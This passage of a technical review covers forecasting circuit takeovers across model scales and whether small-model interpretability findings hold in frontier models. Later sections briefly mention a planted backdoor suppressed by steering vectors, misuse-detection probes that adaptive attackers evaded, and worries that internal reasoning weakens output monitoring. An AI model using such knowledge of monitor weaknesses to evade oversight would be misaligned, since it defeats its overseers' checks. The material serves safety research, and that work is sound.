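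In three blind tests, Howe set the rule before training the new networks. The fixed delay gave correct intervals for 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a new language. The ratio gave correct intervals for all five runs at a new learning rate. This is good evidence that the rules work for these small networks, although the ratio's interval is wide, with an upper end 23% above its lower end. The slowest of the original 30 runs took only 31% longer than the fastest, so those runs alone would give almost as narrow an interval for another run with the same settings. The ratio is most useful when the settings change, because the time of emergence varied threefold across the 80 runs.

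Howe also looked for false alarms by training networks that could not learn to copy, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The precursor rule raised no alarms in these networks. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token helps with something other than copying, and the rule raised a false alarm in all ten networks blocked from learning to copy. These alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement in copying. A component that several circuits can use is therefore weak evidence that any particular one of them is forming.

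The results were worse on modular arithmetic. No forecasting rule could keep false alarms to 5% there, because networks that had been prevented from generalising had stronger signs of progress than networks that were about to generalise.

Howe states that the method has not been established for frontier models. Most abilities of concern have no known precursor. A lab usually has only one run at its largest size, with no blocked runs for comparison, and a change in the training recipe can invalidate the calibration. Nobody knows why the ratio is about 1.19 or whether it depends on the architecture. Prospective tests like these are also rare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, concludes that nearly all evidence for internal early warnings comes from analysing finished runs.

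A precursor could still help to predict how a large run will end. If it appeared at step 90,000 of a 100,000-step run, the ratio would put the circuit's formation at about step 107,000, after training had stopped. Repeating this at several model sizes would give an estimate of the crossover size, but only once training had begun at each size. The forecast also covers only the circuit's formation, not whether the circuit lasts. In a public 70-million-parameter model that Howe examined, the strongest induction score reached 0.93 and later fell to 0.36.

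### Jumps that come from the metric

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that abilities may seem to appear suddenly because of the metric chosen. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, all-or-nothing measures such as exact match can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose a model must get all 20 tokens of an answer right. If each token is right independently with probability 0.8, the whole answer is right 1% of the time. At 0.9 this rises to 12%, at 0.95 to 36% and at 0.99 to 82%. Most of the gain in the score comes near the end, although the probability of getting each token right rises throughout.

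Accuracy can make a gradual takeover look abrupt in the same way, as it does in the two-table simulation. A takeover forecast should therefore also use a continuous quantity, such as each circuit's share of the logit.

The metric argument explains only some of the jumps. Snell and colleagues still found sudden improvement on two benchmarks when they measured the probability of the correct answer. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the literature that better metrics reduce the irregularity but do not remove it.

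Random variation between runs explains some of the rest. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that did not. As size increased, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A researcher with one run per size could still see a jump if the run at one size fell in the lower cluster and the run at the next size fell in the upper one. The clusters remained when the team replaced accuracy with a loss-based measure.

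Language models trained on ordinary text behave similarly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied public models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Some of the smaller models never succeeded at a simple repetition task, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. The probability of the correct token jumped from one saved checkpoint to the next, so a threshold in the metric cannot explain the sudden improvement.

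The crossover may not happen at a single model size, so a better forecast would give the share of random seeds that produce models using each circuit at each size.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes close to measuring this for two competing rules. They trained transformers to turn statements into questions by moving a verb to the front. The training examples fitted both a rule based on sentence structure, which is correct for English, and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, a model scored 100% if it always followed the structural rule and 0% if it always followed the word-order rule.

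With 80 seeds per size, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%, so extra depth made the networks more consistent without making them all follow the same rule. An average would not show this difference, because 70% could mean that every network mixes the rules or that seven networks in ten follow the structural one. The test measures only behaviour, so it does not show whether two networks that follow the same rule use the same circuit.

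### How far small experiments can reach

Lourie and colleagues examined whether they could predict the pretraining loss of larger models from that of small ones. They fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, no usable trend appeared. With 64, the trend was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

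Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings would miss this range about 72% of the time at the smaller size and 27% at the larger. Equal tuning effort at every size therefore puts small models at a disadvantage, which could produce a false crossover between circuits. A forecaster should check that the crossover remains when each size is tuned well separately.

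Even good fits became unreliable far beyond the data. Lourie and colleagues compared several fits, each based on 128 separate runs. They agreed near the measured sizes but diverged at larger ones, mainly because they implied different values for the lowest loss any model could reach.

This uncertainty can affect whether a crossover is predicted at all. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers with normalisation layers placed before or after the main computation in each block. Placing them before worked better at the sizes tested. The fitted curves implied that placing them after would eventually work better if each design could have its own loss floor, but not if both shared one. It was not possible to tell from the data which assumption was right.

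Lourie and colleagues recommend using small experiments to compare model designs trained on the same data. They rely on evidence that such models have similar abilities when their losses are equal, and they warn that this does not hold when the data change. Data may matter even more for mechanisms. In Li and Webb's experiments, which kept the architecture fixed, vocabulary size determined which mechanism the network had when it first became accurate. If a small model was trained on narrower data than a large one, a forecaster cannot attribute a difference in their circuits to size alone.

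### More than two circuits

The theories so far compare two circuits, but a language model contains many, and even a single task may use several. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also explains the model's behaviour on other versions. The circuit did so in fewer than half of the pairs of versions tested. In some pairs, neither circuit explained the other version, and in others, only one did. A forecaster who assumes a task uses only one circuit could mistake a change in the mix of examples for one circuit overtaking another.

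Components also work together. When Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from a checkpoint that had just acquired an ability into the checkpoint before it, they recovered most of the improvement. They had to copy the patterns of several heads, up to 16, because no single head was responsible. The repetition task, for example, required both a previous-token head and a head that copies.

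A circuit's efficiency is harder to measure when it shares components with other circuits. Suppose two circuits each have a squared norm of 100 and share components with a squared norm of 40. Removing one circuit lowers the total by only 60, because the other still uses the shared components. If a third task uses 50 of that 60, removal lowers the total by only 10. Weight decay then puts little pressure on the network to drop the circuit, even if it looks inefficient when measured alone. Training a separate network for each circuit, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition, would not detect this effect.

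Circuits for unrelated tasks also share the network's capacity, which probably helps explain why adding random subtraction answers raised the size needed for addition so much. Memorised items can affect one another too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment in which adding one person's details to the training data increased memorisation of other people's details by a factor of about 7.5. The strength of "the memorising circuit" may therefore depend on which items are in the data as well as how many.

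### Testing a takeover forecast

Nobody appears to have published a forecast, made before examining the larger models, of the size at which one mechanism replaces another in language models. Researchers observed the known changes after the fact. For instance, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that internal planning for an upcoming word becomes more effective as models grow from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on sentence structure and more on meaning when they process artificially scrambled languages. The closest precedent for memorisation is from 2023, when Biderman and colleagues tried to predict, from smaller models and early checkpoints, which sequences a large model would memorise. They did not ask whether memorisation would replace another circuit.

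A convincing test would have to name the competing circuits before anyone looks at the large models. Otherwise almost any internal difference could count as the predicted change. The test would also need a measure specific to each mechanism, such as Li and Webb's flip rate, and evidence that the measure works at both sizes. Li and Webb's small networks identified the pattern with the same kind of attention head that other researchers had found in large language models, but they applied the pattern to new tokens in a different way. A measure designed for how the small networks apply the pattern might therefore detect nothing in a large model, even if the large model handles the task symbolically.

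The forecast should be fitted only to smaller models, and the predicted crossover should lie within the size range of the larger models used to test it. If the crossover lies within the fitted range, the test only shows that the curve can interpolate. Agreement between small models cannot replace a test on larger ones. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tested whether language models learn the direction of cause and effect in 50 invented worlds. At 25 million parameters, results for individual worlds agreed closely across seeds (correlation 0.87), but the correlation between results at 25 million and 1 billion parameters was only 0.08. The overall rate of reversed effects changed much less, from 38% to 32%, so a forecast of the rate could have succeeded even though a forecast for each world would have failed.

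Simple baselines are necessary because a complicated forecast can succeed for uninteresting reasons. One baseline is to predict that larger models will use the same circuit as the largest model already studied. Another is to plot each circuit's share against the logarithm of model size and extend the trend. A third uses only the pretraining loss, which ranked Howe's runs as well as the precursor did. Song and Ye's statistical tests likewise compared their crossing with predictions from the prime alone.

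Several seeds are needed at every size, including the held-out ones. If eight seeds out of ten use the new circuit, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 44% to 97%. With 64 out of 80, it narrows to about 70% to 88%. Ten seeds are therefore enough to detect a nearly complete takeover, but too few to precisely locate the model size at which the circuits are evenly matched.

The test also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for runs that never switch. Li and Webb left such runs out of their plots comparing how long accuracy and the flip rate took to converge. Doing the same in a size forecast could reverse the result. Suppose training lasts 100,000 steps and all ten small networks switch, at step 60,000 on average, but only four of ten large networks switch, at step 40,000 on average. If the forecaster drops the other six, the large networks seem to switch sooner, although most of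 them still use the old circuit at the end. It is better to record those six as "not switched by step 100,000" and to forecast the share of networks that will have switched by then.

Such a forecast is easy to score. If it gives a 70% chance that a network uses the new circuit and eight of ten networks do, its average squared error is 0.17. A baseline forecast of 30% would have an error of 0.41. Li and Webb's task would be a practical place to start, because it has two known kinds of solution, a measure that distinguishes them, and networks small enough to train many times. But a lab may train only one model of the largest size, and one outcome isn't enough to tell whether a 70% forecast was well calibrated.

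## Deciding whether a small-model finding will hold in a frontier model

Researchers found most known circuits in small models, but the findings matter most for frontier models. If one circuit overtakes another between those two sizes, whether a finding still holds in the frontier model depends on the kind of finding.

### What a takeover can break

A circuit explanation is the type of finding most likely to fail in a larger model, because it describes one mechanism. An edit to a model's internals has the same weakness. Based on Yin and Steinhardt's results, disabling the induction heads would weaken a 70-million-parameter model's ability to learn from its prompt but would do little in models with more than a billion parameters.

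A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, for example to detect requests for help with a cyberattack. It works only if the relevant information is present in a form it can read, whichever circuit produces it. When a new circuit takes over, that information could stay where it is, move to another layer, or disappear if it was an intermediate result that the new circuit doesn't rely on. A probe that has lost its signal may give everything a low score, which its operators could easily mistake for an absence of harmful requests.

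Findings about behaviour, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, can still hold after one circuit overtakes another, but only on inputs where both circuits give the same answers. Ordinary test prompts may not include inputs where the circuits differ, such as Li and Webb's prompts with swapped roles.

### The case for transfer

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a law that depends on small-model findings holding in large models. Any laboratory that releases a frontier model would have to release a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have a similar architecture, the same training data and between 0.5% and 5% of the parameters, and the laboratory would train it to imitate the larger model. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the analog for use on the full model.

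Their main evidence comes from steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that researchers add or subtract to change its behaviour. In one experiment they cite, researchers planted a back door (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) and found a vector that suppressed it in a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The vector cut the trigger's success rate from about 100% to under 5% when carried over to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In another experiment, seven vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters worked about as well in an 8-billion-parameter model as vectors found there directly.

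The larger model in these experiments was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas the proposal allows a factor of 20 to 200. Both teams also had to fit a map between the two models' internal spaces, which requires access to the larger model. The experiments therefore show that a known direction can be translated into a model whose internals researchers can inspect, but not that a finding holds in a model nobody has examined.

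Upadhyay and colleagues also give two general reasons to expect transfer: networks represent information more similarly as they grow, and abilities improve smoothly with size. Neither reason rules out a takeover. Two networks can represent the same facts similarly but combine them differently to reach an answer, and one mechanism can replace another while accuracy stays level, as happened in Li and Webb's networks.

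The estimated cost of $92,759 for an 8-billion-parameter analog looks too low. It includes 5,700 GPU-hours of training, which is enough for about 170 billion tokens if each GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and training takes six operations per parameter per token. Using 10 trillion tokens would raise the training cost from $70,000 to about $4 million. A frontier laboratory could still easily afford that, so cost doesn't rule out the proposal.

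The most valuable requirement may be that the small model match the frontier model's architecture and training data. Comparisons published in 2026 suggest that both can matter as much as size.

### Size is not the only difference

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. The tasks were working out who receives something in a sentence like "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", copying from a repeated random sequence, and recalling facts. In Pythia, each attention head has its own keys and values, which determine where it attends and what it passes on. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to disable, starting with the most important, to do 80% of the possible damage.

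| Model | Names | Copying | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The paper gives both figures for the smallest Qwen2.5 model on facts.)

The families differ more from each other than sizes within a family do. But Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, so the attention design may not be the cause. The counts may not be comparable either. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, six heads share each set of values. If disabling one head removes the shared values, six removals could affect up to 36 heads, more than the 22 in the similar-sized Pythia model. That could explain the gap on copying,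 but not the much larger gap on facts.

Results also differ by size within Qwen2.5, where disabling all the attention heads in the first layer cut accuracy on facts by 36% in the smallest model but by 97% and 93% in the two larger ones. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, but three sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, held size roughly constant by studying three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only some of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu sorted attention heads into groups by where they attend, disabled one group at a time, and compared the damage with that from disabling random heads in the same layers.

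On a version of the names task, all three models preferred the right name to the wrong one on nearly every prompt, but they relied on different heads:

- In Pythia, disabling the heads that look at the previous token cut accuracy by 82 percentage points.
- In OLMo, disabling those heads slightly raised accuracy. The most important group was the heads that look at the repeated name, which cost 32 points.
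- In OLMoE, the most important group was the heads that look at the correct name, which cost 18 points.

Xu tested three more tasks, for 12 combinations of task and model in all. No two combinations had the same leading group with a similar effect. Each model was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training rather than to architecture or data. Still, anyone who expected a circuit found in one of these models to carry over to another would often have been wrong, even when the two were the same size.

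Xu's controls also cast doubt on the first-layer result in Qwen2.5. When OLMo continued ordered sequences such as the days of the week, disabling the chosen first-layer heads lowered its score by 81 points, but disabling random heads in the same layer lowered it by 58 on average. Early heads do general processing of the input, so disabling them impairs many abilities at once. Venkatesh's controls came from other layers, so the apparent shift in factual recall may partly be a shift in that general processing.

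### When different circuits are the same mechanism

Comparing lists of components can also suggest a takeover where there is none. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used words from four frequency ranges and a mixed sample, and repeated each extraction three times with new words.

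Repeated extractions often produced different circuits, especially in the largest model, where only 21–27% of a circuit's connections appeared in all three extractions, compared with 68–73% in the smallest model. Yet a circuit from one extraction worked almost equally well on the test data from another. The method was apparently picking different subsets of a redundant mechanism, and a larger model has more such subsets. A researcher who compared circuits by their connections could therefore mistake growing redundancy for a change of mechanism.

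To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task where one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "answer from a memorised table". In the six networks that demonstrably used separate components for the two rules, the components specific to one rule didn't help with the other. A forecaster can't apply this test directly across sizes, because the connections in a small model have no exact counterparts in a large one. Comparing sizes requires a measure of what the circuit does, such as Li and Webb's flip rate.

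Model size accounted for 92.3% of the variation in how well the circuits performed, and word frequency for only 3.4%. But five models are too few to separate the effect of parameter count from the effects of the number of components, the amount of redundancy and how well each model does the task. Makou and colleagues suspect that the last of these is responsible. The 70-million-parameter model got only 30–67% of answers right. The 160-million and 1-billion models have similar numbers of connections and behaved alike despite a sixfold difference in size.

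### What an experiment can certify

Equal accuracy is poor evidence that two models use the same mechanism. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, measured how many attention heads carry a model's answer. They replaced the outputs of chosen heads with outputs from a second prompt and checked whether the model switched to the second prompt's answer. The circuit size is the smallest number of heads for which the model switches more than 90% of the time.

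In one family of language models, the circuit for recalling capital cities had three heads at 0.5 billion parameters, two at 1.5 billion and three at 3 billion, though all the models were at least 99.9% accurate at the task. A trend drawn through the two smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further drop at 3 billion. The difference may be unrelated to size, because under a stricter 95% threshold, GPT-2-sized models that differed only in their random seed also needed either two or three heads.

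He and colleagues also built two small systems with the same input–output behaviour at a chosen delay but different internal wiring. They proved that no number of input–output trials at that delay could tell the systems apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Even with full access, the number of trials needed to certify a claim grows with the inverse square of the distance between the measured quantity and the claim's threshold. Suppose the claim is that the new circuit determines the answer on more than half of prompts. If the true share is 51%, certifying the claim takes about 100 times as many trials as it would at 60%. Establishing which circuit leads is therefore hardest in models close to the crossover.

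Away from such thresholds, certification is practical. He and colleagues registered 223 claims about circuits in seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, and the number of interventions they expected each to need. They certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. In the five models that most often refused harmful requests, they also certified that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Removing that direction cut the refusal rate from 65–91% to at most 1.4%.

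The refusal result gives some reason to expect transfer, because the same kind of mechanism appeared in all five models. But He and colleagues had to find the direction separately in each model, and each certificate applies to only one model and one set of prompts. Xu similarly found that the method for finding circuits worked on all three models, even though the circuits differed. A search method is therefore more likely to transfer to a larger model than a list of components.

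### A decision procedure

1. Name the rival. State which mechanism might replace the one in the finding, and what measurement would distinguish them. For a probe, ask whether the rival would still produce the information that the probe reads.

2. Compare the target's size with the forecast interval for the crossover. If the target is well below it, the finding probably holds. If it is well above, the finding is probably out of date. Inside the interval, the forecast can't settle the question.

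3. Compare architecture and data. Differences in attention design, tokenizer or training data should raise the estimated chance that the forecast doesn't apply. For a mixture-of-experts model it isn't even clear which size to use, since OLMoE has 7 billion parameters in total and about 1 billion active.

4. Check intermediate models from the target's own family. The most informative ones lie just beyond the upper end of the interval, where the old circuit should already have lost its lead. Models below the interval can only confirm what the forecaster already knows. The check should follow the same rules as any test of a takeover forecast, including a measure fixed in advance.

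5. If no forecast is possible, treat the finding as a lead. This is the usual situation, because most safety-relevant behaviours have no known rival mechanism, and some appear only in large models. The finding can suggest what to look for in the target, but nobody should count it as evidence that the target is safe until someone has repeated the analysis there. Someone without access to the target has to fall back on behavioural tests.

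### A worked example

Suppose researchers find a circuit in models of up to 10 billion parameters and forecast that another circuit will overtake it at 40 billion, give or take a factor of three. The frontier model they want to apply the finding to has 400 billion parameters. They also see a 30% chance that the fitted law fails beyond the measured sizes, as it did in several of the extrapolations described earlier.

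Take "threefold" to mean one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, so that the crossover has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 13 and 120 billion. The target is ten times the central estimate, or 2.1 standard deviations above it. If the law holds, the chance that the crossover lies beyond the target is only 1.8%. If the law fails, the researchers have little to go on, so give the old circuit a 50% chance of still leading. Then

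chance that the old circuit still leads = 0.7 × 0.018 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.16

Of these 16 percentage points, 15 come from the possibility that the law fails. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Chance that the old circuit still leads |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Crossover known exactly, if the law holds | 15% |
| Tenfold error | 26% |
| 10% chance that the law fails | 7% |
| Old circuit leads 80% of the time if the law fails | 25% |
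| Target of 80 billion parameters | 33% |

Training more small models to locate the crossover more precisely would gain the researchers about one point, while evidence that lowered the chance of the law failing from 30% to 10% would gain them nearly ten. Precision matters more when the target is close to the crossover, as in the last row.

An analog model would not help much here. At 0.5–5% of the target's size, it would have 2–20 billion parameters, which is below the forecast crossover, so it would probably use the old circuit.

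Testing a model with 200 billion parameters would help far more than a better fit to the small models, provided that the measurement is reliable and the model is typical of its size. Suppose that if the law fails, the circuit that leads at 200 billion also leads in the 400-billion-parameter target nine times out of ten. The chance that the old circuit leads in the target, initially 16%, would then fall to about 2% if the rival leads at 200 billion and rise to about 74% if the old circuit does.

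The 30% chance of the law failing can also affect whether a direct check is worth paying for. If the forecast had put the crossover at 4 trillion parameters, ten times the target's size, the same arithmetic would give the finding a 16% chance of failing in the target. If relying on a failed finding would cost $5 million, the expected loss would be about $800,000, so a $200,000 check that reliably caught the failure would be worth paying for. If the chance of the law failing were only 2%, the expected loss would fall to about $140,000, which is less than the price of the check.

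### Forecasting or repeating the analysis

Once the large model exists and researchers have access to its weights, repeating the analysis is usually the better choice. The computation can be surprisingly cheap. Suppose that each intervention takes two passes through a 400-billion-parameter model with a 20-token prompt, at two operations per parameter per token. The 45,000 interventions behind He and colleagues' most expensive claim of this kind would then take about one GPU-hour at the speed assumed earlier. (The real figure would be higher, because the model has to be spread over several GPUs and short prompts use them inefficiently.)

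Proving that no smaller circuit exists costs more. He and colleagues needed up to 300,000 interventions to rule out every pair of heads in models with at most 165,600 pairs. A model with 10,000 heads has about 50 million pairs. If the number of interventions grows in proportion to the number of pairs, the search would take about 2,000 GPU-hours, or $25,000 at the hourly price in the analog-model estimate. Researchers' time is likely to be the larger expense, because someone has to work out what the circuit does and which other circuits might compete with it.

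Training a new intermediate model just for the check would make little sense, because a 200-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would cost roughly $100 million on the same assumptions. Step 4 is practical only when the laboratory has already trained suitable models for other reasons.

Probes are a good example of why it is often better to work directly on the target model. Google DeepMind uses them to detect attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, so they did not need to assume that results from a smaller model would transfer. Their best probes performed about as well as a language model used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Working on the target model removes the risk that one circuit overtakes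 another between model sizes, but the probes still had trouble with inputs unlike their training data. Existing designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and even the improved designs did not stop attackers who adapted to them.

Laboratories' own accounts suggest they use interpretability tools selectively. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how the Google DeepMind team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it can measure practical progress. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report mostly negative results from applying sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into simpler features, to practical tasks. Google DeepMind uses probes in production, but it also invests heavily in monitoring the reasoning models write before they answer.

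Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months over a full account of how networks work. One reason is concern that reading models' outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models reason more internally. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read internal activity. If laboratories depend more on these monitors, an unnoticed change of mechanism will do more damage.

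Google DeepMind explicitly bets on one kind of transfer. Shah and Farquhar think progress on aligning current models has a good chance of carrying over to future models that could greatly speed up AI research, because the two are similar enough. This transfer is between successive generations of large models, which is a smaller leap than from a model with a few hundred million parameters to a frontier model. The bet also concerns training methods more than particular circuits.

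A forecast is most useful when researchers can't yet repeat the analysis on the large model, either because it doesn't exist or because they have no access to it. A laboratory planning the 400-billion-parameter model in the example could use the forecast to look for the rival circuit in its existing models above 40 billion parameters and develop a way to measure it before the new model finishes training.
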